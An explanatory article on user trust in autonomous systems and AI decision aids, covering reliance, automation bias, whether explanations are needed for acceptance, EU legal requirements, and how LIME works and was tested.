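# User trust in autonomous systems: whether acceptance needs explanation, and the risks of automation bias and second-guessing

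## Trust, acceptance, reliance and explanation: what the words mean

Research on user trust in autonomous systems covers how people decide whether to act on a machine's output and how those decisions affect safety and speed. An autonomous system is a machine that selects or carries out actions without a person approving each one. Much of the evidence comes from decision aids, which advise a person but don't act themselves, so the subject includes them too.

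Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to make such a decision a few years ago. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids.

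Hart could see why the alert might be wrong. Often, though, a user sees only the output and must act on it, check it or ignore it. Checking takes time, which can cancel out the speed that was the reason for using the machine. A common remedy is to have the system provide explanations, and advocates of this approach cite early work such as Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) and Biran and Cotton (2017). Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare lab at Johns Hopkins University, compared an AI tool to a new member of a hospital team, telling Scientific American: "If this new member is unintelligible, people aren't gonna use it."

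Her remark raises the questions of whether people need an explanation before they will accept a machine's output, and whether an explanation leads them to accept more of the right outputs or just more outputs, right or wrong.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. Lee and See link the two through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the machine also affect the intention, and a shortage of time can prevent the user from acting on it. For example,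 an operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

People can also rely on a system they do not trust. A nurse with several patients waiting may doubt an alert but follow it because that is quicker than checking. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, said she followed an alert she distrusted because of rules rather than time pressure. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, the alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for his leukaemia, but she drew his blood because an override needed a physician's approval and she thought she could face discipline if she was wrong. The test came back negative. Her hospital replied that the protocol is a recommendation and that it does not discipline nurses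 for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Whoever is right about the rule, a log of Beebe's actions would show reliance even though she would have reported almost no trust on a questionnaire.

Evidence from people under time pressure is harder to interpret. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment in which 42 volunteers followed a guide robot to a conference room. For some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled, or it stopped and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through, and all of them followed it. The researchers took this as excessive trust and suspected that the robot had become an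 authority figure in the emergency. That may be right, but people who doubted the robot and had no time to think of a better option would also have followed it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores for trust and their tendency to follow an AI system's recommendation. The trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a wider gap between trust and reliance. Students complained of AI's hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, while social barriers kept them from human experts whom they trusted more. Such interviews can show that this gap exists, but not how common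 it is.

Stated trust was closely related to reliance, however, in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Online participants had to escape from a virtual maze in two timed rounds, and chose before each round whether to use a robot guide. Their stated trust and their choice to use the robot had a correlation of 0.745. Two features of the design probably strengthened this correlation. Participants chose before the clock started and had no supervisor or protocol to answer to, so few of the factors that Lee and See place between attitude and action could affect the choice. The trust question also asked whether they had trusted the robot when they made that choice.

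Acceptance is broader than trust or reliance and means willingness to use a system or to have it used. Individual acceptance is one user's decision to adopt the system. Social acceptance is tolerance of the system by the public or an institution, including people who will never use it. A hospital can accept an alert that its nurses ignore, and Beebe relied on an alert that she would not have chosen to accept.

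### Explanations, interpretable models and justifications

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. An explanation of an output mostly supplies information about process, but users may be able to base their trust on the other two. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of purpose-based trust. Acceptance may therefore not require an explanation, but this needs evidence.

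Explainability is the ability of a system, or a tool attached to it, to give people reasons they can understand for the system's outputs. Beebe was complaining about a lack of explainability when she said of the sepsis alert, "I can't know why. I just have to do it."

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its workings directly, without a separate tool to explain it. A sepsis score that adds one point each for fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure, and sounds an alarm at two points, would be interpretable because a nurse could add up the points herself.

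A justification is a reason to think an output is right, and it need not describe how the system reached it. If a system flags likely sepsis and a doctor agrees after looking at the patient's blood results, the doctor has justified the alert without knowing anything about the algorithm.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system computed. Suppose a tool attached to the alert lists fever as the reason, but the model responded mainly to which ward the record came from. The nurse checks, finds a fever and is reassured, although she has learned nothing about why the alarm went off. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that explanations can oversimplify or misrepresent a decision, and that a correct output can come with an incorrect explanation. An unfaithful explanation might still make people more willing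 to follow the system, which is one reason to distinguish acceptance from accuracy.

### Misuse, disuse and human control

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two main errors in relying on automation their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of a crew who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

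False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the condition being detected is. If 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alert that goes off for 90% of the septic patients and 10% of the others will produce 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A nurse who assumes that each alarm is false will be right eleven times in twelve, but if she acts on that assumption, she will miss the nine septic patients the alert flagged. Real systems may do much better. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated for Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still requires staff to evaluate every alert.

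Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses something because the machine did not flag it. Giving Hart's patient the fluids despite the catheter would have been an error of commission, and overlooking a patient's sepsis because no alert had sounded would be one of omission.

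Algorithm aversion is a preference for human over machine judgement even when the machine performs better. Hart overruled an alert because of evidence about the patient, and nothing in the story suggests that he preferred human judgement, since he also refused a human colleague who gave the same order. Second-guessing is a wider term for re-examining or overruling a system's output on a question it was meant to settle, whether or not the user has good grounds.

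How much control a person keeps also varies. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. For example, a nurse is in the loop if a machine proposes a change to a patient's oxygen flow and waits for her approval, and on the loop if it makes the change while she monitors. Approving every change takes more time than monitoring, but monitoring leaves more room for errors of omission because the nurse has to notice the problem herself.

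### One hundred cases

Suppose an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, while User B follows 64 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Since each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right answer.

| | User A | User B | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 72 | 64 | 80 |
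| Wrong outputs followed, of 20 | 15 | 6 | 20 |
| Outputs accepted | 87 | 70 | 100 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs followed) | 75% | 30% | – |
| Under-reliance (share of right outputs rejected) | 10% | 20% | – |
| Correct final answers | 77 | 78 | 80 |

Rejecting an output gains a correct answer if the aid was wrong and loses one if the aid was right, so a user does better than the aid alone only if more than half of the outputs they reject are wrong. User A rejects 13 outputs, of which 8 were right, and finishes with three fewer correct answers than the aid alone. User B rejects 30, of which 16 were right, and finishes with two fewer. User A therefore accepts 17 more outputs than User B but finishes with one fewer correct answer.

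The acceptance rate alone only loosely limits how many answers a person gets right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the best and worst results possible at a given rate, and the same reasoning applies here. Someone who accepts 87 of these outputs could finish with 67 to 93 correct answers, depending on which 87 they accept. Someone who accepts 70 could finish with 50 to 90.

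*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. User A accepted 87 outputs, and accepting that many at random would give about 72 correct answers on average. User B accepted 70, which at random would give about 62. User A beat chance by about 5 answers and User B by about 16. User B is much better at telling good outputs from bad, but loses that advantage by rejecting too many outputs.

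*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, and User A shows this sign by accepting 87% of suggestions from a system that is 80% accurate. Another is accepting wrong suggestions more readily than right ones, which neither user does. Appropriate reliance, following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, would give 100 correct answers. The example treats all errors as equally serious. If a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test, the ranking of the two users could change.

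### How researchers measure these things

Questionnaires measure stated trust. The agreement rate is how often the user's final answer matches the system's (87% for User A). It includes cases where the user would have given the same answer without the system.

To avoid this problem, researchers often have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 experiments. Researchers can then measure how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The design is less realistic, because a nurse at a bedside does not write down her own diagnosis before the alert sounds. Definitions of over-reliance also vary, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. The 75% over-reliance above is a share of the aid's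 wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only correct first answers changed to wrong ones, and divides by all the cases in which user and aid at first disagreed.

Researchers also use "trust" in more than one sense. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, and then answer those five again. They report that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those percentages measure how often the assistant persuaded people, which Lee and See would call reliance.

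The time a person takes to make each decision is another measure, but it is ambiguous because quick agreement can come from well-founded confidence or from not reading the question. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues excluded two participants who took less than five seconds on average to answer the initial questions, which they judged to be a sign of inattention.

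## Arguments for and against needing explanations

The usual argument for explanation is that people use only systems they trust, trust only what they understand, and gain that understanding from explanations, so they will accept a system only if it explains itself. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) give a cautious version in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They infer from the many calls for explainable systems that users may trust a system less if it gives no reasons, and warn that suspicions of bias may slow society's acceptance of the technology. They also allow that some AI systems may not need explanations. Their opening example is one author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because his oncologist explained it. But they say the doctor's bedside manner also won him over, so it is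 hard to tell how much the explanation contributed.

The conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. People who come to understand a system by practising with it could use it without an explanation. The premises also do not show that explaining a system will make people use it, since a person may understand a system well and distrust it for that reason. Either of two claims could be true without the other: that people will not accept a system without explanations, and that explanations make people more willing to accept it.

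The premise that people use only what they trust is most plausible when they have a choice. Melissa Beebe distrusted an alert but drew her patient's blood because of it, and a pedestrian who shares a street with driverless cars never decided to use one.

### Trust without understanding

Miller (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, imagines a medical specialist who recommends invasive surgery and can give no reason except that it feels right. Most patients would want a second opinion, and Miller thinks they should expect a machine to give reasons too. He argues that a record of accuracy may not be enough to earn trust, because people who distrust a system from the start will never use it and so never come to trust it. Others may abandon it after a few mistakes. A patient for whom the system recommends surgery may deal with it only once, too little to build trust through experience.

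Miller's argument shows that people need some reason to trust a system before they have any experience of it, but that reason need not be an explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people have taken paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. On this account, people trust the system of clinical trials, regulators and doctors behind the drug. They would stop trusting an approved drug if they came to believe that the regulator had no interest in patient safety. Babic and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that medicine often has good evidence that a treatment works long before anyone knows why, citing aspirin and lithium among his examples. The same reasoning applies to aircraft engines. Few passengers could explain how they work, but regulators certify them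 and manufacturers are liable if they fail.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Every tablet of a drug is the same, but a model's accuracy can change when a hospital updates it or uses it on a different kind of patient. The institutions for certifying AI are also less developed. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of these standards, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. People can hardly rely on certification in place of explanation until a trustworthy certificate exists.

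A track record also doesn't show whether the system is right in a particular case. Miller's example is a 99% accurate test for an operation that only one person in a million needs. Nearly all its positive results are false alarms, like most of the sepsis alerts in the earlier example. Miller argues that a specialist who could see why the system recommended surgery would catch many of these errors. That would work if the reasons for the wrong recommendations were visibly bad. But a scan or a biopsy might also catch the errors, and the specialist could order one without knowing anything about the algorithm.

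Understanding does not guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs fairly except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this algorithm would justifiably trust it less.

### Whether explanations give understanding

Miller's strongest case for explanations involves users who know the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason. In the example, a company tests a program that ranks job applicants, along with a tool that lists which items in each CV raised or lowered its score. The tool shows that one woman lost points for having been president of a Women in Tech society. The recruiters then ask for the most similar CV that would have made the shortlist, and the tool produces one that leaves out her volunteering and replaces gymnastics with chess. The recruiters decide not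 to use the program.

Miller made up the company but based the case on a real hiring model that Amazon built. By his account, Amazon first noticed that the model almost never shortlisted women and then found the words responsible. Amazon thus discovered the problem from the pattern of results, and looking into the reasons helped to locate it. When gymnastics first appears as a negative factor, on a man's CV, Miller's invented recruiters dismiss it as an anomaly, a mistake that real recruiters might also make.

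The recruiters can learn something from the tool only if its list is faithful to the model. Babic and colleagues doubt that popular explanation tools are faithful in this way. LIME, for example, explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear model that gives the same answer as the complex model for that case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME might report that his income counted against him and by how much. The weights could be different for another applicant, Stacey, because one linear model cannot match the bank's model in every case. Babic and colleagues therefore regard the output as a rationalisation of the decision rather than an account of how the model made it.

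*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with about fifty contributors, argues that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful to a large neural network will be too complicated for its users, while one simple enough for them will misrepresent the network. It adds that explanation tools tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary, where small changes in the input would reverse the output. Users would most want an explanation in those cases. The paper proposes that experts test and certify systems, and that users rely on the certificate as they rely on other professional judgements.

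The dilemma overlooks explanations that leave out a lot but are right about what they include. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who describes the same finding in different detail to a colleague, a student and her parents. If an explanation tool correctly reports that a model would have approved a loan had the applicant earned £5,000 more, she has learned something true and useful about the model, even if she knows nothing else about it. Afroogh and colleagues' argument is stronger against tools whose accuracy nobody has checked, because users cannot tell whether a simplification is true.

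Babic and colleagues propose that institutions justify decisions instead of explaining them. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a judge gave and does not ask what actually led her to the decision. A hospital could defend a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by pointing to medical need and the likelihood of success, even if the algorithm that set the queue is opaque. But they also suggest that a patient's race should perhaps never enter into the calculation, whatever the consequences. Justification reduces the need for explanation in such cases but does not remove it, because to show that race played no part, the hospital would have to know something about how the algorithm works, or at least test how its output changes with a patient's race.

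### Trustworthiness and usefulness as aims

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and colleagues use the name "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis" for the idea that explainability is a suitable way to promote trust. They found this idea throughout the research literature, although some studies had reported that explanations left trust unchanged or reduced it. They suggest this might happen because the user already trusts the system completely, because the explanation reveals a fault, or because the user cannot understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. An explanation that lowers trust by revealing a fault contradicts the hypothesis but still helps the user.

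Kästner and colleagues therefore recommend that designers aim for trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there, which can include being fair, and the person would be justified in believing that it does. People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, as when a judge trusts a racist system for assessing defendants, or distrust one that is, as when an elderly driver distrusts a reliable navigation system.

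They give three arguments for putting trustworthiness first. Designers have more control over trustworthiness than over trust, which also depends on advertising and on what users' friends think. Trust in a bad system is unlikely to survive its failures. And a trustworthy system usually has better consequences than an untrustworthy one, even if people don't trust it. The last argument holds only if someone acts on the output, because reliability makes no difference when everyone ignores the system. Disuse therefore remains a problem for designers who follow this advice.

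Explanations still matter in this account because they can justify a person's belief that the system works. Kästner and colleagues present this as a point about knowledge that no psychology experiment could settle. They say that a new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to her friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it. Babic and colleagues would probably reply that good trial results could justify the oncologist's belief just as well. The definition allows this, so even on this account explanation is only one possible source of justification.

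*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) traces the association between trust and explanation to developers who wanted people to adopt their products. Around 2000, the researchers who built recommender systems understood their own programs and used explanations to win over sceptical customers. After neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, researchers no longer knew why their own systems worked, and they developed new explanation methods to find out. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI that popularised the phrase "appropriate trust", and researchers began to try these methods on ordinary users. Davis and colleagues conclude that researchers kept linking explanation to trust largely out of habit.

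A belief can have commercial origins and still be true. Their more important objection is that a designer who optimises explanations for trust may hide what the system can and cannot do, so that users trust it more than they would have from experience. They recommend measuring whether an explanation helps people do a task. Researchers would compare people who see only the machine's output with people who also see an explanation, and measure how well the person and the machine each do alone. If the machine does best alone, the system should perhaps be fully automated. In the earlier example of 100 questions, users A and B both scored lower than the aid alone, so by this standard neither should have been overruling it.

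### When checking is worth the effort

A different account starts from what it costs the user to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), treat over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of examining an output against what they would gain by it. In simplified form, a user should check an output when

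*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* is the cost of checking it. The user acts on an estimate of *p*, which may be mistaken.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 20% of cases, a wrong answer takes 10 minutes to fix, and a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error. Accepting an output unchecked then takes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes for a check, so the user should accept everything. Over 100 outputs, this takes 200 minutes on average, while checking them all would take 500.

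If an explanation cuts the time for a check to 1 minute, the user should now check every output, and the total time lost falls to 100 minutes. If the explanation takes a minute to read and a check still takes 5 minutes, a user who reads every explanation and accepts every output loses 300 minutes. The explanation may also make the system seem more reliable than it is. If the user then believes that only 5% of outputs are wrong, the expected loss from accepting each one seems to be half a minute, and the user will skip even a one-minute check.

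The effect of an explanation also depends on the stakes. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an explanation cuts the time needed to check it from 5 minutes to 1. If a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so the user should check with or without the explanation, which saves time but catches no more errors. The explanation changes whether the user should check only when a wrong answer wastes between 5 and 25 minutes. This may be one reason experiments disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a reduction when explanations made a hard task easier to check.

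Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. But when a program lists the words that led it to classify a film review as positive, the reader usually still has to read the review to know whether the program was right.

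Besides making checks easier, an explanation could tell the user which outputs to check, as when a sepsis alert cites a temperature that the nurse knows came from a faulty thermometer. Checks are also rarely perfect. If a check finds only a fraction *d* of the errors, the condition becomes *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. In the example, a one-minute check that finds 40% of the errors has an expected benefit of 0.8 minutes, so it is not worth making. A check can also lead the user to reject a right answer, which neither formula includes.

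### Reasons for explanation that do not depend on trust

Some people need an explanation whether or not it affects their trust. Davis and colleagues use the term "imposed users" for those who are subject to a model's decisions without having chosen to use it, such as loan applicants. Miller gives the example of telling a prisoner that he will not get parole today, "but trust us, the model is accurate." Even if the model is accurate, the prisoner has been given no reasons he could dispute. If the model had used someone else's criminal record, a general defence of its accuracy and fairness would not reveal the mistake. He would need to know which facts it had used.

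Developers need explanations to find faults, and critics of explanation largely agree. Afroogh and colleagues, for example, reject explanation as a way to build users' trust but accept that explanation tools can be useful for debugging.

It is harder to say whether assigning responsibility requires explanations. Miller says that early medical expert systems were good at diagnosis but doctors rejected them, because nobody accountable for a decision would accept an answer they could not reason about. He cites no study to support this. After an accident, investigators may need to know whether a sensor sent bad data, the model misread good data, or a person dismissed a correct warning. They might be able to establish this from a log of inputs, outputs and human actions, without any explanation of the model. To decide whether the person was at fault, they would also have to work out what she could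 have known when she acted, which may depend on what the system showed her.

### What European law requires

European data protection law is mainly concerned with the ability to contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

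In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in Case C-203/22 how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data were used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on each side. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", it seems that it must be faithful to the real procedure to some degree, which could be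 a problem for a company that relies on an approximate explanation tool.

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. In the inequality above, such awareness may raise a user's estimate of *p*, but it does not reduce *c*.

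As of December 2026, most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which grew out of a November 2025 proposal by the European Commission, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about solely automated decisions, and a chance to contest them | May 2018 |
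| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy among staff, with no guaranteed level | February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias | December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for people affected by certain decisions | August 2026, but see below |

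Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 86*, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which may be closer to a justification than to an account of how the model works. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, but not AI in critical infrastructure. A sepsis alert regulated as a medical device would generally fall under Annex I instead, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about it.

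It is doubtful that anyone can use the right today. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments leave the starting dates of duties they do not address unchanged, which would mean that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, a bank that scores loan applicants with an existing system could refuse a request under Article 86 now and keep refusing after 2027, as long as it did not significantly change the design. An applicant whom the system rejected without human involvement would still have the GDPR rights that the Court upheld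 in the Austrian case.

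## The early studies behind the claim that explanations raise acceptance

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, the tool whose explanations Babic and colleagues regard as rationalisations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They write on the first page that people who "do not trust a model or a prediction" will not use it, but they cite no evidence. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which proposes a way to assess explanation methods, quotes their sentence alongside the claim that "people more likely accept models that are interpretable". The sentence does not support that claim, because it only describes what people do when they lack trust.

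Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations help people trust and use machine learning, provided the explanations are faithful and intelligible. But their own experiments tested whether explanations help people find faults in a model. They cite two older studies for the effect on acceptance.

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Its explanations are local, meaning each one covers a single output and is meant to be accurate only for similar inputs.

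Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as coming from an online discussion group about atheism rather than one about Christianity. LIME explains the label in four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the message, deleting a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original message.
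4. It fits a simple linear model to the results. This model has a score for each word and adds up the scores of the words in a copy. Errors on copies with large weights count for more, and only a few words can have a score other than zero.

The scores are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

In symbols, let *f* be the classifier and *g* a candidate for the simple model. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

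ℒ(*f*, *g*) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* reproduces *f* near the original message:

ℒ(*f*, *g*) = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, each weighted by π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weights shrink as *D* grows. The second term, Ω(*g*), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most *K* words and to infinity otherwise, which makes *K* a strict limit. Trying every set of *K* words would take too long, so LIME chooses the words with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak scores to zero, and then calculates their scores by least squares.

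Suppose the classifier gives the three-word message "posting on prayer" an 80% probability of atheism. Deleting words can produce only eight versions, counting the original, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose also that each deleted word halves a version's weight, and that the explanation can use two words.

| Words kept | Weight | Classifier's probability | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
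| posting, on, prayer | 1 | 80% | 78% |
| posting, prayer | 1/2 | 80% | 78% |
| posting, on | 1/2 | 92% | 96% |
| on, prayer | 1/2 | 20% | 24% |
| posting | 1/4 | 92% | 96% |
| prayer | 1/4 | 20% | 24% |
| on | 1/4 | 50% | 42% |
| none | 1/8 | 50% | 42% |

The best linear model starts at 42%, adds 54 points for "posting" and subtracts 18 for "prayer". The word "on" makes no difference. The estimate is 2 points off for the original message and 8 points off for copies with neither "posting" nor "prayer", which have little weight. The word scores are also approximate, since deleting "posting" from the message lowers the probability by 60 points rather than 54. But a user would correctly learn that the classifier depends mostly on a word that has nothing to do with religion.

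Ribeiro and colleagues found this fault in a real classifier. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages, but LIME's explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind its output. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group, but it would not help classify text from other sources.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes LIME's limits. LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because greying out patches does not isolate the colour of the whole picture. If a model behaves in a very non-linear way even close to the case in question, there may be no linear model that is faithful to it, although LIME can estimate how poor the fit is and report that to the user. LIME could also be slow. In 2016, it took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but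 about ten minutes for each image that Google's Inception neural network classified.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on simple models that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This partly answers Babic and colleagues' doubts, but people need LIME for complex models, where nobody knows the right words to check its explanations against.

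### What the LIME experiments compared

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME's explanations on simulated users, programs that recognised every untrustworthy word in an explanation and discounted it. The simulations could show that the explanations contained useful information, but not that people would use it. The researchers then ran three experiments with people.

In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, chose which classifier would do better in the real world, the faulty one or a version trained on messages from which the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. To find out which was better, the researchers tested both on new web pages about atheism and Christianity.

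| | Accuracy on the original messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by accuracy on the original messages would have meant picking the worse classifier. The workers instead saw a handful of documents, with the words that had influenced each classifier, and most of them picked the better one. They did best when LIME produced the explanations and an algorithm chose documents that together covered as many of the important words as possible.

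However, no group in this experiment saw only the documents and the classifiers' outputs, so it is unclear how many people would have chosen correctly without explanations. All four versions, with 100 people each, included explanations; they differed in how the explanations were made (by LIME or a simpler method) and how the documents were chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on messages from the same collection and still missed its serious problems. This suggests that the explanations probably helped, but not by how much.

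In another experiment, online workers tried to repair the faulty classifier. Ten people read its explanations and marked words that it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person. In each of two further rounds, five new people worked on every classifier from the round before, which produced 250 classifiers by the end. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The repaired classifiers did much better on the new web pages, although the workers had no training in machine learning and did not know that those pages existed. The experiment again compared two ways of choosing documents. The result supports using explanations for debugging, which Afroogh and colleagues also accept, but nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to use a classifier.

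The best-known of the three experiments did measure trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to call any animal on snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight outputs were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which picked out the snow, and answered again.

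Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations therefore lowered trust, appropriately, because the classifier was bad.

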